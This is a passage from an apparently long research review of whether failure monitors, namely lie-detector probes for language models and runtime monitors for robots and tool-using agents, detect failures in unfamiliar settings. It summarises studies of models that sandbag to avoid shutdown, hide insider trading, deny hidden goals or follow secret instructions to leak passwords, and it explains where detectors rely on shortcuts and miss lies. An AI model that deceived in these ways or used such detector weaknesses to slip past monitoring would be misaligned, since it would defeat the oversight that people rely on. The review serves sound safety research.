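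Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, directly measured how much ten models relied on shortcuts. The models were trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. Earlier research had identified five shortcuts that such models use, including choosing an answer close to words from the question, and choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "Who". For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and measured how much accuracy each model lost on the second group.

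They then ranked the ten models by their average reliance on the shortcuts, and separately by their accuracy on SQuAD and on five unfamiliar datasets. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (45 for ten models), with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

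| Ranking by accuracy on | Correlation with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 |
| SQuAD (the ordinary test) | 0.70 | 6 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 |
| Average of the five unfamiliar datasets | 0.72 | 6 |

Štefánik and colleagues give the TriviaQA correlation as both 0.81 and 0.87, but the scores they list for the ten models yield 0.81. They give a correlation of 0.76 for the average, but that figure appears to include SQuAD itself. Using only the five unfamiliar datasets yields 0.72.

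Scores on SearchQA and Natural Questions predicted shortcut reliance much less well than scores on the ordinary test. The researchers suspect this is because the passages in these two datasets have an unusual format, and the scores mostly reflect how well a model handles it. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, yet it lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy when a shortcut did not work. The model least reliant on shortcuts, a version of ELECTRA-Large, lost 3.61%. This ELECTRA model came first on only one unfamiliar dataset, SearchQA, which ranked the ten models badly overall. A test set that ranks a group of models well overall may therefore still put the wrong model first.

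TriviaQA alone matched the shortcut ranking better than the average of all five datasets did, so adding test sets does not automatically improve a verdict. Averaging helps when the test sets all measure roughly the same ability and their errors cancel out, but it can hurt when some of them measure something else. TriviaQA's lead over the average is only two pairs, though, and a different choice of ten models could easily reverse it. The gap between TriviaQA, which disagreed with the shortcut ranking on 4 pairs, and Natural Questions, which disagreed on 20, is much more convincing.

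It would also have been hard to choose TriviaQA in advance. A model trained on TriviaQA lost an average of 15.3% of its accuracy where the shortcuts failed, compared with 3.2% for the same kind of model trained on SQuAD. A tester who knew only this would probably have rejected TriviaQA as a test set. The result also suggests that the datasets share shortcuts, in which case relying on a shortcut could raise a model's score on both the familiar and the unfamiliar test.

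The comparison also covers only five shortcuts that were already known, and measures them only on SQuAD. Natural Questions' low correlation makes it a poor test for these shortcuts, but it may still detect other weaknesses that could cause failures in use and that the other datasets miss.

### Failures hidden within one test set

Success may not even carry over from one part of a test set to another. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of test examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They trained up to 4,200 models for each benchmark and recorded which examples each model got right. A program then searched for the group of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ordinary accuracy. The researchers then checked the correlation on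 models not used in the search.

In one benchmark, the models learned from four collections of chest X-rays and had to recognise abnormal images in a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the familiar collections and their accuracy on all 71,433 images in the fifth was 0.86. On a group of 55,000 of those images, about three quarters, it was -0.60. Both can be true because a large gain on the remaining images can outweigh a small loss on this group. If a better model gains 20 points on a quarter of the images and loses 3 points on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 2.75 points. The researchers also found groups with clearly negative correlations in the other benchmarks, and these groups ranged in size from 6% of the examples in a set of sketches to about half in a set of online comments.

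The negative correlation for the X-rays persisted even in models with a different kind of architecture from those used in the search. Randomly chosen groups kept the positive correlation, and on the examples that models most often got wrong it was close to zero. So the pattern seems to be more than a lucky find from searching thousands of examples, but this doesn't prove that shortcuts cause it. Systematic labelling errors could contribute, since a better model's predictions would match wrong labels less often.

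Choosing the images farthest from the training data, as measured by a separate image model, did not reveal the groups. When the researchers tested general models that connect images with text, without training them on the benchmarks, the correlations on the selected groups were positive again, between 0.62 and 1.00. This fits the idea that the other models had learned shortcuts from the benchmarks' training data. But the researchers warn against treating it as evidence that the general models are robust, because the "familiar" and new images may have been equally unfamiliar to those models, or the models may have seen both before.

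Splitting a test set is easier when testers already suspect a particular shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trains a text classifier on data in which a cue involving an actor correlates with the label. It compares standard training with invariant risk minimisation, which favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sets of training data.

| Test texts | Standard training | Invariant risk minimisation |
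|---|---|---|
| No actor cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Standard training has the higher simple average across the three rows, 73.4% to 70.4%, because its gains when the cue agrees with the label outweigh its losses when the cue contradicts it. The other method is the better choice for someone who expects the cue to mislead.

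The engineer could split her test in the same way. If she suspects that her monitor responds to episode length, she can compare long successful episodes with short failed ones. A monitor that relied on length would rank most of those pairs the wrong way round, even if its AUROC over all 1,000 episodes was 0.93.

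## Do lie detectors recognise kinds of lying they were not trained on?

Lie detectors for language models gave an encouraging result on unfamiliar tests, and researchers then checked them on many more. This is the fullest such case in AI safety. A lie detector is a failure predictor where the failure is a lie and each kind of lying is a regime. For example, a model might hide an illegal trade from its employer, play down its own abilities or agree with a user's mistake. Developers would like to catch all of these, as well as kinds that nobody has recorded yet.

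In most of this research, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The definition does not require intent, which is hard to establish for a language model. Beliefs are also hard to establish, so researchers usually ask the model a question neutrally, treat a consistent answer as its belief, and then check whether the model contradicts it when it has a reason to lie. For example, a model may say that a television personality went to prison, then deny it when told to act as the family's publicist.

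Most detectors are probes, like Fomin's for malicious prompts. A typical one works like this:

1. Collect honest and dishonest responses, for instance by instructing the model to be honest in half the cases and dishonest in the rest.
2. Record the activations h at one layer of the model as it processes each response.
3. Find weights w such that the score w·h + b tends to be high for lies and low for honest responses. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.
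4. Average the score over the words of a new response, and raise the alarm above a threshold, often one that flags 1% of harmless responses.

### From one model to the next

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated conversations, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers called probes promising but "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

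In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate was 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC, but that result covers only a few settings and one model.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the same role-playing data with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 on one set of insider-trading responses, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each test set reached 0.87 to 0.95 on new examples from that set, so the activations contained enough information for better scores.

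They then split the activations into 100 main directions of variation and searched for a few that would let a probe trained on role-playing also work on the other test sets. Using 8 to 15 directions raised the two lower scores to 0.929 and 0.832, but the search used labelled examples from the test sets. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any test data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The role-playing data could therefore support a more general detector than ordinary training produced, but finding it required labelled examples of the new lies.

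An independent researcher got worse results with five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but only 0.468 across the 30 transfers to a different dataset. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing usually scored sandbagging lower than honest answers, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The lowest was for Llama 3.1 8B, though Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 with the same model and pair of datasets. The two tests used different layers and differed in other ways, so whether a detector looks weak or reversed can depend on technical choices.

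Formatting might have caused the reversal, because the role-playing data consist of free conversation and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. In a follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter model, the same researcher replaced every sandbagging response with one fixed sentence stating the chosen answer. The AUROC rose from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged over the whole response, but fell from 0.577 to 0.385 for one that averaged over the last four tokens (words or parts of words). The form of the response clearly affected the scores, but both probes scored below chance (0.5) when the form was uniform. The replacement also removed the model's reasoning, so format alone may not explain the changes in score.

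### Twelve settings for lying

The largest test of unfamiliar lies comes from Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Earlier detectors had often learned from lies that somebody else had written for the model. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that this taught them the wrong features, so they collected lies that the models produced themselves. They built 12 settings and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The main kinds were:

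| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | Under pressure, the model contradicts a fact that it states correctly when asked neutrally |
| Sandbagging | The model picks a bad chess move after learning that playing too well will get it shut down |
| Unfaithful reasoning | The model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, then gives an explanation that leaves out the star |
| Sycophancy | The model abandons its stated belief to agree with the user |
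| Role-play | As a drug company's spokesperson, the model gives a false reason for a recall |

The researchers used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors, rather than probes. They adjusted each model's weights so that it correctly answered questions such as "Did you lie?" about a transcript. Each training set had about 5,000 examples. The researchers trained on half the lie types and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

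The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other types. That is barely better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied, which scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training did not close the gap. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without this training.

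Some detectors recognised lies they were not trained on. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others, and training on cases where a model denied it could draw pictures with text characters helped detect sandbagging in chess. But detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. The drawing and chess cases share few surface features, though, apart from the model's claim to be bad at something, so the detector may have learned a narrow concept in that case.

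The researchers offer three explanations for the failures:

- The model may have no access to the cause of its answer. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation receives no information about the star, the model is inventing a plausible reason and has nothing to confess.
- Some supposed lies may be reflexes. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model unsure of its answer may simply drift towards whatever the user suggests.
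- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a spokesperson may, for the moment, hold the spokesperson's beliefs.

In each case, a detector could do well on familiar types of lying by learning to recognise the setting. These explanations fit unfaithful reasoning, sycophancy and role-play respectively. They fit the chess case less well, because the model has been told exactly why it should play badly. Yet sandbagging was the hardest type to detect.

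### How much can wrong labels explain?

If some responses labelled as lies were reflexes or sincere statements, those labels were wrong. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled responses using simple signals, such as whether the model changed its answer after a hint. They then gave GPT-5 the full background and had it relabel the responses, which changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% in one sycophancy setting. GPT-5 agreed with a human on all ten sycophancy examples, but on only eight of ten factual lies and seven of ten cases of unfaithful reasoning.

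The effect of random labelling errors is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share e of the examples labelled as lies are honest, and that the same share of those labelled as honest are lies. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

observed AUROC = A × (1 − 2e) + e

A perfect detector would therefore score 1 − e. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, it would score 0.75, about what the detectors scored on unfamiliar lies. But they scored 0.95 on familiar lies, which would be impossible if more than 5% of those labels were random errors. Random errors can explain the gap only if they were much more common in the labels for unfamiliar lies.

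Systematic labelling errors are a bigger problem. Suppose every change of persona in the role-play data is labelled a lie. A detector that recognises changes of persona will then score highly on new role-play examples and poorly on sandbagging. Adding more examples labelled the same way would not expose the mistake.

The problem is worse for "model organisms", models that researchers train to have some flaw so they can study it. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model was meant to secretly believe that its user was a woman, but it assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations where gender mattered.

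They therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning. They also checked whether some of the models acted on the belief in unfamiliar situations. One model, asked by a user to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, used the feminine form but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. These checks make the labels more credible, but they restrict the test to lies that show up in the model's reasoning.

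### Prompted, trained and spontaneous lies

With these better labels, Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt had induced with lies that training had instilled. These are the median AUROCs of three detectors:

| What the detector reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the response, as in the 2025 probes | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 |
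| The model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Training may not be the cause, because the trained models also lied about different things. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The probe that reads the response and the detector that uses unrelated questions did poorly again, so the subject or style of the lie was already a problem for them. The "Did you lie?" probe did well, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that training caused its drop on the trained models. All 13 models derive from two closely related ones, so other models might behave differently.

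A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect's written reasoning, performed best. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses, was 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed what the suspect believed, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning.

Spontaneous lies, which the model tells without being instructed to, may be even harder to detect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes on a dataset in which the model has both harmless and embarrassing information and a user asks about it. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.98, but only 122 of the 2,928 lies in the test were spontaneous. The rest followed an added instruction to deceive. The researchers also compared each lie with an honest response to the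 same question. Across two models and two sources of training data, the lie got the higher score 90 to 100% of the time when it was prompted, but only 53 to 72% of the time when it was spontaneous. At the working threshold, the 70B probe flagged 2% of the spontaneous lies.

Spontaneous lies were so rare in the test that missing nearly all of them barely affected the overall score. But Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues do not take these misses as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the lies were very subtle. In one case the model was supposed to reveal that a refugee shelter had received only 60% of its promised food. The response labelled deceptive said that the programme was meeting 82% of its commitments, but also that the last delivery was 40% short. A detector of plain falsehoods could reasonably give that response a middling score.

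*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found that classifiers trained on spontaneous deception did better on instructed deception than classifiers trained on instructed deception did on spontaneous deception. Most training sets use instructed lies because they are easy to collect in large numbers, but detectors trained on spontaneous lies may generalise better.

### Actors and instructions

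In role-play, a probe can succeed by detecting who is speaking instead of whether they are lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant would say. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. They then placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, which removed that clue.

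They also tested whether probes confuse honesty with obedience. In this test, the model has to solve 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. Here are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier probes and a new one:

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
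|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Judged by the first column alone, the five earlier probes would seem about equally good. The probes in the top two rows were trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training sets, and one of them fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the label.

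The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. Its training data included questions for which the prompt required the wrong answer, so obeying the prompt meant saying something false. As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. The score of 0.976 is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters.

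But obedience cannot be the only shortcut. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt failed the obedience test almost completely, yet scored 0.901 with the character prompts, where the true answer also goes against the prompt. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 with the character prompts. The researchers conclude that other shortcuts probably remain to be found.

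### Detectors that carry over

Several studies found much better transfer. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies elicited in one way from one family of language models also detected lies elicited in another way from a different family. The probe also worked in other languages, even after the researchers lengthened the honest prompts to match the prompts that elicited lies. These results make prompt length and a shared template less likely explanations for the transfer, but the study did not test spontaneous lies.

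In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statement, about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds and on some earlier tests of deception. But the probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on sycophantic lies and on a test in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including these last two, did well on all of them.

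So a single direction in the activations can separate truth from lies in every kind they tried, which means a general detector is possible for those kinds. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind, so its success is in-distribution and does not show that it would work on a kind missing from its training data. Yoo and Skapars likewise needed labelled examples of the new lies to find their best directions.

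Ying and colleagues also found that the similarity of two probes almost perfectly predicts how well one will do on the other's data. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, they measure similarity as

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ describes how the activations vary together on the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for an ordinary measure of the angle between the directions.

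The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. Probe B was trained on the test domain and is almost perfect there, so a probe that agrees with it will usually be accurate too. The result helps explain why some transfers fail, but the formula can't predict transfer to a new kind of lie in advance, because calculating it requires data from that kind and a probe already trained on it.

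The strongest evidence for transfer is in *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood, in 28 families. They avoided most of the difficulty of establishing what a model believes by using statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. For example, a model gives a correct answer, is asked "Did you answer accurately?" and says no. They estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Their larger probes take input from several layers and many tokens at once.

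The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that carried out tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking passwords. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probes' best AUROCs on two collections of tasks were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions.

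A probe could partly succeed here by recognising the secret instructions. But the test counted an agent's actions as innocent until it started on the harmful task, even though the instructions were already present. Based on the numbers of actions in the first collection, a probe that recognised only the instructions would score about 0.81 to 0.85 on the three largest agents, and the actual scores are clearly better.

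The researchers also tested the probe on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that secretly did badly at maths. Cooney and colleagues' own probes did much worse. However, a simple method did as well as the new probe. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured the probability it gave to admitting the lie and to denying it. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The good scores on hidden goals are therefore weak evidence that the probe learned something general about lying from the 163,016 transcripts.

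### Variety, labels or the choice of lie?

The variety of the training data explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. When Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues increased the number of families from 14 to 28 while keeping the number of transcripts at about 39,000, the average AUROC on the agent tasks changed by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one sometimes added 0.02 to 0.05. Increasing the total number of transcripts helped more consistently. Hopkins and colleagues also found no benefit from combining datasets. When Cooney and colleagues gave one probe more varied training data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

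Varied training data seems to help when it keeps a probe from relying on a particular shortcut. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues was trained on only three topics, but its training data included orders to answer falsely, which separated telling the truth from following instructions.

The agent test may also have been too easy to show the value of variety. In 19 of the 28 training families, as in the agent test, the transcript ends with a question about the model's own conduct and a short answer. So although the sabotage was new, the probe was still judging a short answer to a familiar kind of question. Asking such a question may be a good way to build a monitor, because it turns many kinds of deception into one kind of lie. But the result is then weaker evidence that the probe would recognise an unfamiliar lie without the question.

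The studies also differ in model size, which could explain some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.98. The probes of Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues scored far lower on the smallest model in each family. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that detection of prompted lies improved with the model's general ability, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Hopkins and colleagues got their main results from fine-tuned models of at most 27 billion parameters, and they call their experiments with larger ones inconclusive. The largest agents in the other study had at least 397 billion parameters.

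Disagreement over what counts as a lie can reverse a detector's test result. When a user asks a model to play a dishonest person, Ying and colleagues count its true statements as lies because they violate the user's expectations. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the false statements would be the lies, so a detector that passed the test with one set of labels would fail it with the other.

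Scores depend most visibly on which kind of lie is held out. A single detector's scores often vary more between kinds of lie than average scores vary between detectors. But this effect is hard to separate from uncertainty about the labels. Detectors do best when a model plainly contradicts a known fact, which is also when researchers can be most confident that it lied. They do worst on sycophancy, omissions and unfaithful reasoning, where people disagree about whether the model lied. Researchers who insist on reliable labels will therefore tend to test on the easier lies. If they include the doubtful cases, they cannot be sure whether a low score is caused by the detector or by wrong labels.

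The chess setting could help separate these explanations, because researchers can check the model's ability by having it play without the threat. They could train the large probes on the 163,016 transcripts and test them on sandbagging by the Gemma models, using only positions that a model reliably solves without the threat. They could run this test with and without the follow-up question, and compare both results with the model's own answer to "Did you lie?" to see how much the training had added.

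## Do monitors for robots and software agents catch failures in new settings?

It is usually easier to tell whether a robot has failed than whether a chatbot has lied. For example, a block is either on the stack or not, so researchers can trust most of their labels. It is harder to tell what a test holds out, because "unseen" can refer to the robot's task, the program that controls it, or the way it fails.

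### Scoring an episode as it unfolds

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. A runtime monitor updates its score at each step, using only what has happened so far.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a monitor that checks whether the robot is behind schedule:

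1. Take successful demonstrations and label each moment with the share of the time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.
2. Train a probe to estimate this share from the policy's activations.
3. Calculate μ, the average length of a successful demonstration.
4. At step t of a new episode, compare the probe's estimate with the share that would remain in an average success:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

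Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 40% of the time should remain. If the activations look as though 75% remains, the score is the difference, 0.35.

The researchers evaluate the monitor at the episode level, using the highest score in each episode, and at the state level, comparing individual moments. At the state level, they count every moment after a hand-marked point of failure as failed.

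Elapsed time alone could do well on both measures. The score rises with t even if the probe's estimate never changes, failed attempts often continue until time runs out, and failed moments come late by definition. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the monitor with a plain timer, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the probe. This concern is realistic because Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, that monitors which add up their scores over the whole episode detect failures mainly because failed episodes are longer.

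An AUROC also doesn't show how late the alarm comes. On familiar tasks in simulation, with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the progress monitor had caught 19% of failures by the middle of the episode and 64% by the end.

### Tasks, policies and failure modes

Researchers might hold out a task by training a monitor on stacking blocks and testing it on pouring coffee beans. They hold out a policy by training on one policy's attempts and testing on another's. To hold out a failure mode such as dropping objects, they would have to remove every episode with a drop from the training data, whatever the task, and then test the monitor on drops.

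Most papers hold out tasks or policies, so most failure modes still appear in the training data, as in the Linux study's tests on new workloads. For example, a dropped knife is only partly a new kind of failure for a monitor trained on dropped blocks.

Every failure in the test is new to a monitor trained only on successes. But a single score per task can still hide a failure mode that the monitor always misses. For example, the progress monitor should detect a robot that gets stuck, but it may miss one that puts the wrong object in the bowl on schedule, because that robot doesn't fall behind.

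### Unseen tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their monitor on a real robot arm with six tasks. They trained the probe on three tasks, tested it on the other three, and repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the three training tasks. The mean state-level AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best competing method.

| Unseen task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.94 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.87 |
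| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 0.84 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.84 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.75 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.60 |

Running all 20 splits keeps the result from depending on one choice of split, but the splits are not independent tests because they reuse the same six tasks. Each task has only ten successes and ten failures. With so few episodes, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.10, so chance could account for much of the spread in the table.

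The tasks were also new only to the probe. The researchers had trained the policy on all six, so its activations may track progress better on these tasks than on one the policy had never seen.

In the robot test, holding tasks out seemed to improve the probe's scores. The AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26 when the probe's training data included that task and 0.84 when it didn't. Nothing in the method explains this gain. The paper also reports an average of 0.78 for familiar tasks, although its six scores average 0.72. The simulated test is more informative because it has 100 episodes for each of six tasks. Its episode-level AUROC was 0.909 on familiar tasks and 0.900 on unseen ones.

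*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for a monitor that learns from both successes and failures. One part of the monitor scores the current camera image. The other predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next movements, and scores that prediction. Either part can raise the alarm. The researchers chose three of ten simulated tasks at random, trained the monitor on the other seven, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.677 on the three. Guessing gives 0.5, and the same monitor scored 0.770 when trained on all ten tasks.

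The three "unseen" tasks were one of 120 possible sets, and another set might have given a different result. The monitor's lead over the best competitor, which scored 0.661, was also much smaller than the reported standard deviation of 0.070. Liu and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using other episodes of the same three tasks. The result therefore applies to a team that has already recorded some attempts at the new task, and it does not show how well the monitor would work before then.

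On familiar tasks, changing only the rule for setting thresholds lowered the image-scoring part's balanced accuracy from 0.744 to 0.618, a bigger drop than the one from familiar to unseen tasks.

The two studies also report different measures, AUROC for the 0.81 and balanced accuracy for the 0.677. If a monitor's scores for failures and successes followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.73. More than half of the apparent gap between the studies could therefore come from the choice of measure.

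### Transfer between policies

A monitor that doesn't use a policy's activations can be applied to a different policy without modification. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a monitor around a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after given movements. A second network scores the episode from the series of predictions. It learns only from final outcomes, so no one has to mark when a failure began.

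The researchers trained the monitor on one policy's attempts and tested it on another's, using three policies (ACT, π0.5 and SmolVLA) on the same type of robot arm:

| Policy in training | Policy in the test | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the tested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

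Someone who ran only the test that trained the monitor on π0.5 and tested it on ACT could have reported that it works as well on new policies as on familiar ones, while the reverse test would have suggested that it hardly works on new policies.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 behaves in more varied ways than ACT. If π0.5 is told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it may miss the lion, pick up the banana and go back for the lion, whereas ACT may fail after the miss. A monitor trained on ACT would then mistake the start of π0.5's recovery for a failure. This explanation is plausible, but by the same reasoning a monitor trained on π0.5 should also have worked well on SmolVLA, where its AUROC was only 0.67.

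Differences in success rates may also have contributed. ACT succeeded in about half of its attempts at two of the tasks but only 8% of its attempts at the third, a Lego task. With the three tasks pooled, ranking episodes only by task, with Lego as the most likely to fail, gives an AUROC of about 0.71 on ACT. On π0.5, which succeeded 18 to 22% of the time on each task, no ranking by task can exceed about 0.54. A monitor trained on ACT could therefore have learned to recognise the Lego task, which would be nearly useless for predicting failures of π0.5. Per-task scores would help to test this explanation.

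Liu and colleagues found a milder asymmetry. On the policy π0, their monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.818 after training on another policy, OpenVLA, and 0.865 after training on π0 itself. On OpenVLA, it was 0.676 after training on π0 and 0.770 after training on OpenVLA itself.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the direction of transfer. In a simulated transfer to OpenVLA, Zhang and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of only 0.64 but a balanced accuracy of 0.90. The AUROC uses the highest score in each episode, while the balanced accuracy uses a threshold that changes over time. The researchers also chose the threshold's sensitivity to maximise balanced accuracy.

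### Language-model agents

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) predicted whether language-model agents would complete tasks that require software tools. A text encoder turns each action, and each response from the environment, into a list of numbers. A small trained network then combines these lists into a single point for the episode. For each new task, the predictor needs labelled examples, normally four successes and four failures, so it cannot predict the first failure on a task. It averages the examples' points into a typical success and a typical failure, and scores a new episode by which is closer.

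The researchers used three language models and three benchmarks, which covered customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis. They always tested the monitor on new tasks. When they trained it on one model's episodes and tested it on another's, the average AUROC was 0.795. Training on episodes from two models raised the AUROC on the third to 0.835, close to the figure of about 0.86 for models included in training.

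Gill and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of models, because all the models attempted the same tasks. But for each model, they kept only tasks on which it had both succeeded and failed at least eight times. On the function-calling benchmark, this left 36 training tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. So adding DeepSeek's episodes to GPT-5-mini's also added at least 57 tasks, which may explain part of the improvement.

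The predictor did not carry over to unseen benchmarks:

| Benchmark in the test | Trained on that benchmark | Trained on the other two | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.923 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| Function calling | 0.879 | 0.763 | 0.807 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.793 | 0.623 | 0.678 |

The predictor scored 0.816 on an unseen benchmark, but a network with random weights (last column) did slightly better, because it too received labelled examples of each new task. Training on the other benchmarks had made the predictor worse, although its score would look like successful transfer without the last column.

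The low scores on medical diagnosis are partly due to chance in the episodes. The researchers had each model repeat only its final diagnosis, ten times after the same consultation. The ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in just 40 to 61% of episodes, depending on the model, so even a perfect predictor could score only about 0.89 to 0.95. That limit doesn't explain why training on other benchmarks did worse than no training.

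### Learning only from successes

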